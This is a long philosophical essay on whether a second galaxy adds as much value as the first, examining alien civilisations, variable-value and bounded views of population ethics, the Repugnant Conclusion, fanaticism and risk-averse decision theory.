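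*Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if humanity never settled space, other civilizations would claim at least 84 per cent of the resources we would have used. This is the post's best guess, based on simulations by Tristan Cook from 2022. A more conservative estimate, derived from work by Finnveden in 2019, is 64 per cent. If this is right, and if the other civilizations would create as much value as we would, the loss from extinction would be at most 16 per cent of what Bostrom assumed, or 36 per cent on the conservative estimate.

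Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, so they are not simply forecasts about aliens. Under this theory, we should consider everything that our choices are evidence for. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us, our choice is evidence that they will make the same one. The post therefore gives more weight to possible universes in which the copies control more resources in total, and civilisations tend to be more common in those universes. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be nearly empty or crowded, and that others would recover none of our galaxies if it is nearly empty and 90 per cent if it is crowded. The ordinary average is 45 per cent. If our copies control nine times as many resources in the crowded universe, it gets nine times the weight, and the average rises to 81 per cent.

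Under causal decision theory, only the effects of our own choice count. The universes that matter most are then those where our descendants can obtain the most resources, which are the ones where we are alone. The post describes the claim about other civilisations as "mostly incorrect" on this theory. It suggests that someone unsure between the two theories should still act on the evidential one, because an enormous number of copies would raise the stakes, but it says this reasoning is not fully rigorous. Someone who rejects evidential decision theory can reasonably ignore the 84 per cent figure.

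The claim that so much less value would be lost if we went extinct also assumes that other civilisations would use the galaxies about as well as we would. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to the same series of posts, treats this as a separate hypothesis. A total utilitarian counts alien welfare as much as human welfare, but a civilisation could spread through space without creating much welfare. If others produced a tenth as much value per galaxy as we would, and colonised 84 per cent of the galaxies we would have colonised, they would replace only 8.4 per cent of the lost value.

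Even if we accept both hypotheses, safety still matters far more than speed. If the loss from extinction is 16 per cent of the original estimate and the loss from delay is unchanged, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 8 million years instead of 50 million. With the conservative estimate, it is worth 18 million. Others might also settle some of the galaxies that we lose through delay, which would reduce that loss. If they recovered the same share of the loss in both cases, the figure would return to 50 million years.

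The existence of aliens would have a larger effect on how important it is to prevent extinction relative to making sure that a spacefaring humanity has good aims. The post concludes that, if aliens would do as well as we would, preventing extinction may be at least 84 per cent less important by comparison. Extinction would leave the galaxies free for aliens. A human civilisation that filled the galaxies with little of value would keep aliens out, so their existence gives no similar reason to worry less about that outcome.

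The same post points out that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after us. If one were certain to settle space 100 million years later and do as well as we would have, our extinction would reduce the number of galaxies settled by only about 2 per cent, on Ord's figures. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of only about a million years. This argument doesn't depend on evidential decision theory or on aliens, but it requires confidence that such a species would appear. If the chance were 50 per cent, the expected loss from our extinction would still be about half of everything within reach.

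## Which moral theories say that the second galaxy adds less?

Bostrom's comparison assumes that people in the last galaxy add as much value as people in the first. Philosophers have proposed several theories on which the last galaxy adds less. On these theories, the second galaxy can be almost worthless or almost as valuable as the first, depending on the details.

Suppose that n people live in each of two galaxies over its whole history, that they all have the same positive welfare, and that nobody else ever exists. Under total utilitarianism, the second galaxy then adds as much value as the first.

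### The Repugnant Conclusion as a motive

Several of these theories began as attempts to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) illustrates it by comparing a billion very happy people with a much larger population whose lives of drudgery are only just worth living. If each happy person has a welfare of 100 and each of the others has 0.01, the larger population has the greater total once it exceeds 10 trillion. Total utilitarianism then implies that the larger population's world is better, which many people find impossible to believe.

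Parfit's own worry was only partly about numbers. Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that he also worried that the experiences and activities that do most to make life worth living would disappear.

In the Repugnant Conclusion, a large enough number of lives makes up for their lower quality. Adding a second galaxy where people are just as happy doesn't lower the quality of life, so someone can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that two galaxies are twice as good as one, as critical-level utilitarians do. Their theory implies only a weaker version of the conclusion, in which enough lives just above the critical level are better than any population of excellent lives.

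### Average utilitarianism

On average utilitarianism, the second galaxy adds nothing, because it leaves the average welfare of everyone who ever lives unchanged.

Average welfare is undefined for a world in which nobody ever lives, because it would be zero divided by zero. So although average utilitarianism implies that two galaxies are exactly as good as one, we can't use it to work out how much better one galaxy is than an empty universe.

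Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population of drudges has low average welfare however large it is. It also makes quantity matter very little in less extreme cases. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people with a welfare of 1. We can either double their welfare or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Doubling their welfare raises the average to 2, while creating new people can't raise it above 1.5 however many we create, so average utilitarians prefer to help the existing people.

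Sider thinks that this neglect of quantity is hardest to accept when there are few people. He uses Parfit's example of Adam and Eve, who could create 100 people with a welfare of 99 each. Adam and Eve would each have a welfare of 100 either way. Creating the new people would lower the average from 100 to about 99.02, so average utilitarianism implies that Adam and Eve ought not to create them, even though the new people would have wonderful lives and nobody would be worse off.

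Another objection is that we could raise the average by killing people whose welfare is below it. But if the average covers everyone who ever lives, killing someone doesn't remove them from it. It shortens their life, which lowers the average if their remaining years would have been good, unless others benefit. Hurka's more general reply, quoted in the blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), is that principles about the value of populations were never supposed to be the whole of morality, and that we need separate constraints, in particular against killing existing people.

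### Variable-value views

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the thought that extra people have more value when there are few people than when there are many. According to Sider, Hurka supported this by comparing people with endangered species. We try much harder to save the last few members of a species than to save one member of a common species.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a similar view in 1989. On the simplest version, the value of an outcome is

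V = (average welfare) × g(N),

where N is the number of people who ever live. The function g increases with N but flattens out towards a ceiling. For small populations, g is nearly a straight line, so V is nearly proportional to total welfare. For very large populations, g hardly changes, and only the average matters.

Tarsney and Thomas also describe a more general version, which replaces average welfare with some increasing function of it. The average is the same with one galaxy as with two, so the value of the second galaxy relative to the first still depends only on g.

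Suppose that g(N) = N/(N + K), where K is the population at which g reaches half its ceiling. If each galaxy has a population of n, the second adds K/(2n + K) times as much as the first. This is a third if K = n, and about 98 per cent if K = 100n.

The answer therefore depends on the scale K, which the table gives in galaxies of n people. The last column gives N/(N + K), the fraction of average welfare that a person must exceed for adding them to 20 billion inhabited galaxies to be an improvement.

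| K, in galaxies | Value of the second galaxy relative to the first | Value of the 20-billionth relative to the first | Welfare an extra person needs, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 33% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 98% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 20 billion | almost 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 trillion | almost 100% | 98% | 1% |

Choosing a large K makes the view almost linear, but it also weakens the protection against the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the people in one galaxy have a welfare of 100. If K is one galaxy, their value is 50, and no population with an average welfare below 50 can match it. If K is 100 galaxies, slightly more than 10,000 galaxies of people with a welfare of 1 would be better than the happy galaxy. If K is 2 trillion galaxies, slightly more than 100 such galaxies would be enough, as on total utilitarianism.

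### The Sadistic Conclusion

Another objection to average and variable-value views is that they imply it is sometimes better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people whose lives are worth living. Greaves calls this the Sadistic Conclusion in *Population axiology*.

For example, suppose 100 people have a welfare of 10, and we must add either one person with a welfare of −10 or 100 people with a welfare of 1. Adding the miserable person lowers the average to 9.8, while adding the 100 people lowers it to 5.5. Average utilitarianism therefore favours adding the miserable person. So does the variable-value view with K at 100, which gives the two outcomes values of 4.9 and 3.7 respectively.

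Both views reach this result because they can count adding a good life as making things worse, even when it affects nobody else. Greaves says many people are willing to accept that on reflection, but she finds it puzzling how the outcome could be worse when the extra people are, if anything, glad to be alive.

Critical-level utilitarianism is linear in resources, but it also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, since many lives slightly below the threshold can together be worse than one life of suffering. The Sadistic Conclusion is therefore not an objection to diminishing value as such.

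Every theory of population may have some counterintuitive implication. Arrhenius (2000) proved that no such theory can satisfy all the conditions he laid down, and Greaves concludes from results like this that we seem to be choosing which intuition we are least unwilling to give up. If so, the Repugnant Conclusion alone can't be a decisive reason to think that the second galaxy adds less.

### Can we work out how large K should be?

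Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, show how to put an upper limit on how quickly the value of extra people can diminish. They assume that adding a person with an excellent life by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, doesn't make the world worse. They also assume that the future will be long and that most people in it will be better off than the professor.

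Adding the professor then lowers the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. The outcome is worse unless the increase in population makes up for this. Suppose value is average welfare times N to the power α, and average welfare is γ times the professor's. The increase in population is then enough only if α is at least 1 − 1/γ, which is 0.67 if future people are three times as well off as the professor and 0.80 if they are five times as well off. With these values of α, the second galaxy adds 59 or 74 per cent of what the first did.

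These views also imply something like the Repugnant Conclusion. When α is 0.67, about 32 million people with a welfare of 0.1 are better than 1,000 people with a welfare of 100. When α is 0.80, about 5.6 million are enough. Spears and Stefánsson think that anyone who rejects total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion should find this just as repugnant.

Under the same condition, g(N) = N/(N + K) requires K to be at least (γ − 1) × N, where N is now the number of people who will ever live. If future people are on average twice as well off as the professor, K must be at least as large as the entire future population. If that population fills 20 billion galaxies, the second galaxy adds practically as much as the first, and the last adds at least a quarter as much as the first. If future people are ten times as well off as the professor, the last galaxy adds at least 81 per cent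 as much as the first.

This is a strong argument against combining a small K with the belief that we will settle many galaxies. It doesn't rule out a small K altogether, because one could insist that adding an excellent but below-average life to a sufficiently large and happy civilisation makes the outcome worse. That seems hard to accept if the reason for letting value diminish was to give some weight to quantity.

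### Sider's alternative and its problem with equality

James Hudson argued in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* that Hurka's compromise was no improvement on the average and total views. Sider took Hudson to mean that every such compromise has the problems of average utilitarianism, and constructed a counterexample, which he called geometrism.

To find the value of a population in which everyone has a life worth living, we list people from best off to worst off. The first person counts fully, the second person's welfare is divided by r, the third's by r², and so on:

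V = u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

The constant r is slightly greater than 1. People with negative welfare go on a separate list, which starts with the worst off.

Under geometrism, adding a person whose life is worth living always makes the outcome better. Everyone below the new person moves down one place and so counts for less. But each place on the list now belongs to someone at least as well off as before, and the list is one place longer. Geometrism therefore avoids the problem of Adam and Eve.

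It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because total value has a ceiling. If everyone has welfare w, the ceiling is w × r/(r − 1), however many people there are. The second galaxy adds 1/rⁿ of what the first did. If we write r as 1 + 1/K, where K again sets the scale, this fraction is about 37 per cent when K is the population of one galaxy and 99 per cent when K is 100 times as large.

Sider didn't accept Geometrism himself, partly because it can favour inequality. In Greaves's example, Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20. Geometrism implies that moving 40 units from Jim to Bob, which would leave both with 60, makes things worse, since Jim's welfare counts fully and Bob's is divided by r. With r at 1.01, even giving each of them 60.1, a higher total, would be worse than leaving Jim with 100 and Bob with 20. Utilitarians may be indifferent to equality, but hardly anyone thinks that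 inequality is good in itself and worth a loss of total welfare.

If value is a function of total welfare, everyone's welfare counts equally, even when value is not simply the sum of that welfare. But geometrism gives less weight to the welfare of people who are less happy.

Rank-discounted utilitarianism tries to remedy this by reversing the list, starting with the worst off and giving less and less weight to those who are better off. If everyone is equally happy, the order doesn't matter, so the second galaxy has the same relative value as under geometrism. But adding someone with a good life pushes everyone who is better off down the list, which can remove more value than the new life adds.

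### Parfit's objection to a limit on quantity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered whether the value of quantity is limited in any one period. On this view, each extra person alive at the same time adds less value, but each further generation keeps its full value. Inhabiting two galaxies at once would then be less than twice as good as inhabiting one, while inhabiting one galaxy for twice as long would be twice as good.

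Beard and Kaczmarek believe that Parfit once found this view attractive. He rejected it because he thought suffering should never count for less, however many people exist. Limiting the value of good lives but not the badness of lives of suffering leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion.

Parfit imagined an enormous population in which nearly everyone is much happier than most people today, but one person in every 10 billion has a life not worth living. If all these people live in the same century, the value of the good lives reaches the limit while the badness of the bad ones keeps adding up, so the outcome is very bad. If the same people are spread over 10 billion centuries, the outcome is very good. It is hard to see why timing should matter so much, since the same number of people are happy and the same number suffer in both cases.

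Applying the limit across all of time removes the difference between the two outcomes, but Beard and Kaczmarek point out that it leads to another absurdity. Suppose that the good lives in R galaxies have a total value of R/(R + 1), and that the bad lives in each galaxy subtract 0.1. The net value is then

V = R/(R + 1) − 0.1R.

The value is 0.40 for one galaxy, 0.47 for two and 0.45 for three. It falls to zero at nine galaxies and is negative after that, so ten galaxies would be worse than none, even though their populations are all equally happy.

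Parfit later adopted the Simple View, which holds that every life worth living is good in itself and that the value of such lives never diminishes. *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view* (2001) argues that Parfit's original objection to a limit on quantity fails, but raises another that also applies to many other utilitarian theories.

The Simple View doesn't settle whether two galaxies are exactly twice as good as one. In a posthumous paper, Parfit suggested that an outcome is better in one way if it gives people more benefits in total, and in another if it gives each person more. The second galaxy increases the total benefits and leaves the benefit to each person unchanged, so it makes the outcome better overall. But Parfit also explored the idea that worlds with different numbers of people are only imprecisely comparable. If they are, there may be no exact answer to how much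 better two galaxies are than one.

### Bounded total utilitarianism

We can avoid Parfit's objection by adding up good and bad lives before applying a limit. This is what bounded total utilitarianism does. Forethought writes it as

V = f(W),

where W is total welfare and f always increases but never goes above some ceiling. As long as each galaxy contains more good than bad, another galaxy increases W and so makes the outcome better.

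Forethought uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as an example of f. It is almost a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. If S is the amount of welfare at which it begins to level off, the value of welfare W is tanh(W/S). When S is the welfare of one galaxy, one galaxy has a value of 0.76 and two have a value of 0.96, so the second adds 27 per cent as much as the first. When S is the welfare of 100 galaxies, the second adds 99.98 per cent as much as the first.

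Variable-value views with similar scales gave 33 and 98 per cent, but the two kinds of theory have quite different implications. Since f always increases, bounded total utilitarianism ranks all certain outcomes as total utilitarianism does, so it too implies the Repugnant Conclusion. It doesn't imply the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding a good life always makes things better and adding a bad one always makes them worse.

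A ceiling can limit how much better the world of drudges is. Suppose that f(W) = W/(W + K), where K is now an amount of welfare. If the happy population's welfare is 100K, its value is about 0.99, and even an infinite number of drudges could be only about 1 per cent better. But if the happy population's welfare is K, its value is 0.5, and enough drudges could be almost twice as good.

Anyone whose main aim is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion therefore has little reason to choose bounded total utilitarianism. Its main attraction is that, with a ceiling on value, no prize can be good enough to justify every risk.

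### What if the second galaxy repeats the first?

On all of these theories, two galaxies have the same value whether their inhabitants live completely different lives or identical ones. Someone who values variety would disagree, because a second galaxy might add less if its inhabitants repeated lives that others had already lived.

Suppose that there are M possible kinds of life, that the first life of each kind adds 1 unit of value, and that repeats add nothing. Each new life is equally likely to be of any kind. After n lives, the chance that nobody has lived a particular kind is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/M) when M is large. The expected value is therefore about

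M × (1 − e^(−n/M)).

A second galaxy with another n lives adds e^(−n/M) times as much value as the first. This is 37 per cent if M equals n, and 99 per cent if M is 100 times n. The figures are the same as for geometrism, with the number of kinds of life in place of K.

Small changes in how we distinguish kinds of life can greatly change M. If lives can differ in b independent yes-or-no features that matter, M is 2 to the power b. On Bostrom's estimate for simulated people, a galaxy with 10^11 stars could support about 10^43 lives in a billion years. The second galaxy would then add less than 0.1 per cent of what the first did if there were 140 features, but more than 99 per cent if there were 150.

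Human lives differ in far more than 150 ways, so exact repeats would almost never happen by chance. Valuing variety would therefore make the second galaxy much less valuable only if similar lives counted as partial repeats. A life that differs from another only in one breakfast presumably adds little variety, but it is much less clear how to count two happy marriages or two careers in mathematics.

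The model also assumes that nobody plans which lives to create. If M is at least 2n, a civilisation could avoid repeats by assigning different kinds of life to each galaxy, and the second galaxy would add as much as the first. If M equals n, planning would let the first galaxy contain every kind of life, and the second would add nothing. Linearity concerns the best use of resources, so the planned case is the relevant one. If all kinds are equally good, value is then linear until the kinds run out and constant afterwards. If some kinds are better than others, a civilisation would create the best ones first, so additional resources would add less value even before the kinds ran out.

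### Do identical lives count twice?

Someone might deny that an exact copy of a mind adds value for either of two reasons. They might think that two minds in exactly the same state have only one experience between them. Bostrom argued against this in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), holding that two brains in identical states have two distinct experiences. Or they might accept that there are two experiences but deny that the second adds anything of value.

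The case for counting copies is clearest for suffering. If a thousand people were in exactly the same agony, it would be strange to say that the pain of 999 of them made nothing worse. Total utilitarians also count every copy of a happy life, because each person enjoys their own life no less if someone in another galaxy is living the same one.

However, many people would feel that filling the universe with copies of a single blissful mind would waste most of it. If they count repeated suffering fully and repeated happiness not at all, then enough galaxies with the same mixture of many good lives and a few bad ones would be worse than none, as in the ten-galaxy example above. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to let repeated suffering count for less as well, or accept that repeated happiness has some value that doesn't diminish.

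In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do once technology had solved their practical problems, Bostrom discusses a similar concern about "interestingness". Technology might alter our minds so that we never felt bored, but we could still run out of objectively interesting things to do, and our lives might be less valuable as a result.

If novelty matters, the value of the second galaxy depends on whether an activity has to be new to the person doing it or new to the universe. If it only has to be new to the person, everyone in the second galaxy can discover music, mathematics and friendship for themselves. Value would then be linear even if nobody there did anything that had never been done before. But if an activity has to be new to the universe, the first galaxy may use up most of the important discoveries, and the second would add less even if its people enjoyed their lives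 just as much.

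## Would it be right to risk a good small future for a vast one?

Someone who isn't troubled by the Repugnant Conclusion or by repeated lives may still reject linear value because of the gambles it favours. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

His example is a society that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have ended war, and Earth is a natural paradise. But their society never spreads beyond the solar system, and it ends when the Sun becomes a red giant in about five billion years.

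If an ideal society could flourish around each of the roughly 10^22 stars within reach, linear value implies that common-sense utopia achieves at most one part in 10^22 of the possible value. MacAskill's intuition is that it achieves far more.

### Double or nothing

This implication looks even stranger when we apply it to gambles. Suppose we could bet a common-sense utopia around one star on a fair coin toss. If we win, we get equally good societies around two stars; if we lose, we go extinct. On the linear view, tossing the coin is exactly as good as keeping the utopia. The same is true of a second toss that would turn two stars into four, and of every doubling toss after that.

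Agreeing in advance to 73 such tosses is therefore exactly as good as keeping utopia. We would have one chance in 9.4 × 10^21 of winning every toss, and the prize would be 9.4 × 10^21 stars. If the prize were all 10^22 stars, the gamble would be better than utopia, although it would almost certainly end in extinction.

MacAskill objects to linear value even when the odds are much less extreme. He compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If value is linear in resources, the gamble has an expected value of 2 and the common-sense utopia a value of 1, but he thinks choosing the gamble would be problematic.

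The table adds a gamble from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future. Each figure is the gamble's value divided by that of a guaranteed common-sense utopia, so the gamble is better if the figure is above 1. R is the number of stars with a utopia around them.

| Gamble, with extinction otherwise | Linear, R | Square root, √R | Bounded, R/(R+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 20 stars | 2 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
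| 0.001% chance of 10^22 stars | 10^17 | 10^6 | 0.00002 |
| 73 heads in a row for 10^22 stars | 1.06 | 10^−11 | 2 × 10^−22 |

If value grows with the square root of resources, utopia is better than the first and third gambles, but the second is a million times better than utopia. So diminishing value is not enough to rule out all of these gambles, but a low ceiling on value is. MacAskill thinks that if value has a ceiling, common-sense utopia probably achieves more than half of the maximum. In that case, no gamble with less than an even chance of success could be better than utopia, however large the prize.

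Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, which complicates the comparison. Another participant in the symposium found common-sense utopia appealing partly because it guarantees a future for existing people and those they love. To set that concern aside, we can suppose that extinction would come only after everyone now alive had died of old age. The 10 per cent gamble may then seem somewhat less bad, but betting everything on 73 heads in a row still seems absurd.

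### Fanaticism and the St Petersburg game

Fanaticism is the claim that a tiny chance of a vast good is better than a certain, modest good. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) defines it more strictly as the claim that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

If we rank gambles by expected value, any view that puts no ceiling on value is fanatical about good outcomes, meaning that however small the chance of winning, a large enough prize makes the gamble better than a certain good. On the linear view, a chance p of more than 1/p stars is better than one star for certain. If value grows with the square root of resources, the prize has to be more than 1/p² stars.

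The St Petersburg game shows how much trouble this can cause. We toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and we get 2^n galaxies if that takes n tosses. We have a ½ chance of 2 galaxies, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds one galaxy to the expected number, which is therefore infinite.

If value is linear, the game is better than any result it could have. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how strange this is in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* by imagining two separate games. Whatever the result of the first, we would give it up to play the second. That seems to make the second game better than the first, even though the two are identical.

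Under the square root, the game is only as good as a guaranteed prize of about 5.8 galaxies. But if the prizes are 4^n galaxies instead of 2^n, its expected value is infinite again. Under R/(R+1), where R now counts galaxies, the original game is as good as about 3.2 guaranteed galaxies, and no prizes could raise its value above the ceiling of 1.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem arises even if we don't calculate expected values. If a view is fanatical, we can choose a series of prizes so that a ½ chance of the first is better than getting some starting prize for sure, a ¼ chance of the second is better than getting the first for sure, and so on. A game that offers all of these chances is at least as good as any one of them alone, so it is better than every prize you could win in it.

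MacAskill mentioned a related argument for a ceiling on value. If the axioms of expected utility theory are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, they require value to be bounded.

If we were certain that we could never have more than 20 billion galaxies, the St Petersburg game would be much less of a problem, because its expected prize would be only about 35 galaxies. But anyone who gives some probability to unlimited resources can't dismiss the game so easily, and may also have to consider infinite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatical view will almost inevitably prefer any chance of an infinite good to any certain finite good. They imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible but still spend almost everything they have looking for it instead of building a utopia.

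This might make little difference to what we should do now, because helping our descendants survive and flourish is plausibly also the best way to pursue infinite value. But it would change our reasons. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give us an infinite reward, rather than to avoid lung cancer.

### What does a ceiling cost?

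Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a ceiling has serious drawbacks. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. He then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

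Each exchange looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must accept one of three conclusions:

- **Recklessness:** a tiny enough chance of a vast enough good can be better than any certain good. This is fanaticism about good outcomes.
- **Timidity:** at some point, even a very slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
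- **Non-transitivity:** each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

A ceiling on value leads to timidity. Suppose a civilisation is certain to settle 1,000 galaxies and value is R/(R+1). The civilisation should refuse to trade them for a 99.9 per cent chance of 20 billion galaxies, because 1,000 galaxies already provide more than 99.9 per cent of the maximum value. This seems far too cautious.

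The problem also arises when success is unlikely from the start. Suppose we have a 10 per cent chance of being able to use a machine that would save 1,000 people. We can modify it to save 10,000, but it will then have a 1 per cent chance of failing and saving only 999. With a second modification, it would save 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 modifications, it would save 10^1003 people, or nobody if it fails. Each modification is very likely to save ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. But if saving 1,000 people is already close enough to the ceiling, at least one of the modifications is not an improvement.

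A ceiling on value can also make trivial harms decisive. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life come extremely close to the ceiling, and we must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives us 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of suffering on tails. The second gives us 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of suffering on tails. The extra second of suffering may outweigh the extra happy years, because those years add almost no value.

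A ceiling on value doesn't rule out every gamble with a small chance of success, either. If we are almost certain that the world is already close to the ceiling, most of what we can still achieve may depend on the unlikely possibility that it isn't.

Rejecting transitivity would avoid both recklessness and timidity. But if each ticket is better than the one before and the first is better than the last, no ticket is the best. Rejecting transitivity would also undermine the question about two galaxies, because we can't assign consistent values to outcomes we rank in a circle.

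MacAskill accepts that views with diminishing value are "really problematic" too, and says he has no positive view he is excited about. The gambles against common-sense utopia therefore count against linear value, but they don't show that a bounded view is better overall.

### Are the numbers too large to imagine?

A defender of linear value might reply that we can't trust our intuitions about 10^22 stars. In psychological experiments, people often don't value a benefit much more when it goes to many more people. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that we might explain away the intuition against fanaticism in this way, since ever larger prizes are hard to comprehend.

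They add that in real life, anyone who offered us a tiny chance of an enormous prize would probably be mistaken or trying to trick us. We may bring these suspicions to thought experiments where we are supposed to ignore them.

This reply doesn't challenge the claim that two galaxies are twice as good as one. It also somewhat weakens MacAskill's intuition that common-sense utopia achieves most of what matters, because we can hardly picture even one planet full of flourishing people, let alone 10^22. But it is much less convincing when applied to the 10 per cent gamble, where the prize is only 20 times larger and the probabilities are easy to understand.

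People might feel the same reluctance when no large numbers are involved. Someone might prefer saving 100 lives for certain to a 10 per cent chance of saving 2,000. They may think it wrong to gamble with people's lives, or they may simply dislike risk. In either case, they could still think that the last 1,900 lives matter as much as the first 100.

### Could the gamble be better but wrong to take?

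We can combine total utilitarianism, as a theory of value, with a rule against taking reckless gambles. On this view, a 10 per cent chance of a utopia 20 times the size of common-sense utopia is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, but we ought not to take the gamble.

A natural rule forbids imposing serious risks on people without their consent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, appeal to such a duty to explain common intuitions about risk, though they don't claim that it exists. The duty would explain why a government shouldn't stake everyone's life on a coin toss, even if the expected benefits were enormous.

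With this rule, two galaxies can still be exactly twice as good as one, but the gambles remain strange. Suppose a natural process, rather than anyone's choice, will either give us common-sense utopia or expose us to the 73 coin tosses. If the gamble is better, we should hope for the coin tosses, and a rule about how people may act can't make that hope more reasonable.

The rule could instead be to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But almost any outcome is extremely unlikely if we describe it in enough detail. Ten years of happy life could go in countless different ways, each with a tiny probability, and we can't ignore them all.

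Beckstead and Thomas propose a version that avoids this problem. We ignore the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, up to some small total probability, except to break ties. But wherever we put the threshold, we treat probabilities just above and just below it very differently. If the threshold is 0.001 per cent, we avoid fanaticism about chances below that, but a 0.0011 per cent chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain good. And 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold are no better than a single life with a probability just above it.

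Someone who accepts such a rule can still say that two galaxies are twice as good as one, and four twice as good as two, because an even chance is never small enough to ignore. They can therefore consider any single double-or-nothing toss acceptable but reject a package of 73. But the rule doesn't help with MacAskill's milder case, since nobody would want to ignore a 10 per cent chance.

### Is it risk that we dislike?

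We might prefer common-sense utopia because we dislike risk, even if every further star would add as much value as the last. Expected utility theory can represent this preference only by making the utility of further stars diminish. Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, represents attitudes to risk separately from utility.

To apply it, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected utility theory, the weight is the probability p itself. A risk-averse person uses a smaller weight, such as p^1.5 or p².

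Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50. But if her weight is p^1.5, an even chance has a weight of about 0.354, and the second reserve is worth only

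0 + 0.354 × 100 = 35.4.

Sheila therefore chooses the first reserve, although the hundredth species would please her as much as the first.

If we use p² for galaxies instead, a 71 per cent chance of two is as good as one for certain, just as it is with the square root. The two views agree about every choice between a guaranteed number of galaxies and a gamble that leads either to a larger number or to extinction. MacAskill's examples are all of this kind, so they can't show whether we think further stars add less value or simply dislike risk.

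We can tell the two views apart using gambles that carry no risk of extinction. Suppose we must choose between 101 galaxies for certain and a gamble that yields either 102 or 100. Someone who values R galaxies at the square root of R needs only a 50.1 per cent chance of 102 to accept the gamble, because value hardly diminishes between 100 and 102. Someone who values galaxies linearly but weights a probability p as p² still needs 71 per cent.

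How much someone values each outcome can explain some risk-averse preferences, but not all of them. It explains Sheila's choice, since a critic might say that anyone who prefers 49 species to an even chance of 100 can't value 100 more than twice as much as 49. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe someone who prefers a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of the small benefit, a 1 per cent chance of a large one and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same person prefers a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit to a 2 per cent chance of the small one. These preferences conflict in expected utility theory, because the first requires 2 per cent of the small benefit's utility to be more than 1 per cent of the large one's, and the second requires the opposite.

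Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are rational. Buchak (2020), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends them against Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who had both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational.

If Buchak is right, we can't decide whether two galaxies are twice as good as one by asking whether an even chance of two or none is as good as one for certain. That test assumes the independence axiom, which her theory rejects. A risk-averse person could still call value linear if they required the same 71 per cent chance of the highest number, with the lowest as the alternative, before giving up the middle number for certain, whether the choice was between 0, 1 and 2 galaxies, 0, 10 and 20, or 100, 101 and 102. Two galaxies would then be twice as good as one in the sense that the second added as much value as the first, but an even chance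 of two or none would be worse than one for certain.

Risk aversion of this kind doesn't eliminate fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas point out that even after risk weighting, a large enough prize outweighs any small probability unless utility has a ceiling. With p², it would take more than 10^44 stars to justify a gamble with a one in 10^22 chance of success, far more than we can reach. But a 0.001 per cent chance of 10^22 stars would still be a trillion times better than common-sense utopia. To prefer the utopia, we would have to raise p to a power of more than 4.4, and we would then also prefer five galaxies for certain to an even chance of 100.

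### Does risk aversion favour extinction?

In the gambles against common-sense utopia, extinction is the worst possible outcome, so risk aversion favours safety. Pettigrew argues that the opposite can be true if some futures would be worse than extinction.

He considers a total utilitarian who thinks humanity has one chance in 100,000 of a billion very happy years and one in 10 million of a billion equally miserable ones. The chance of extinction within a century is 1 per cent, and otherwise the future is middling. If we make extinction slightly less likely, all the other futures become more likely in proportion. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 then adds about a billion happy years of life in expectation.

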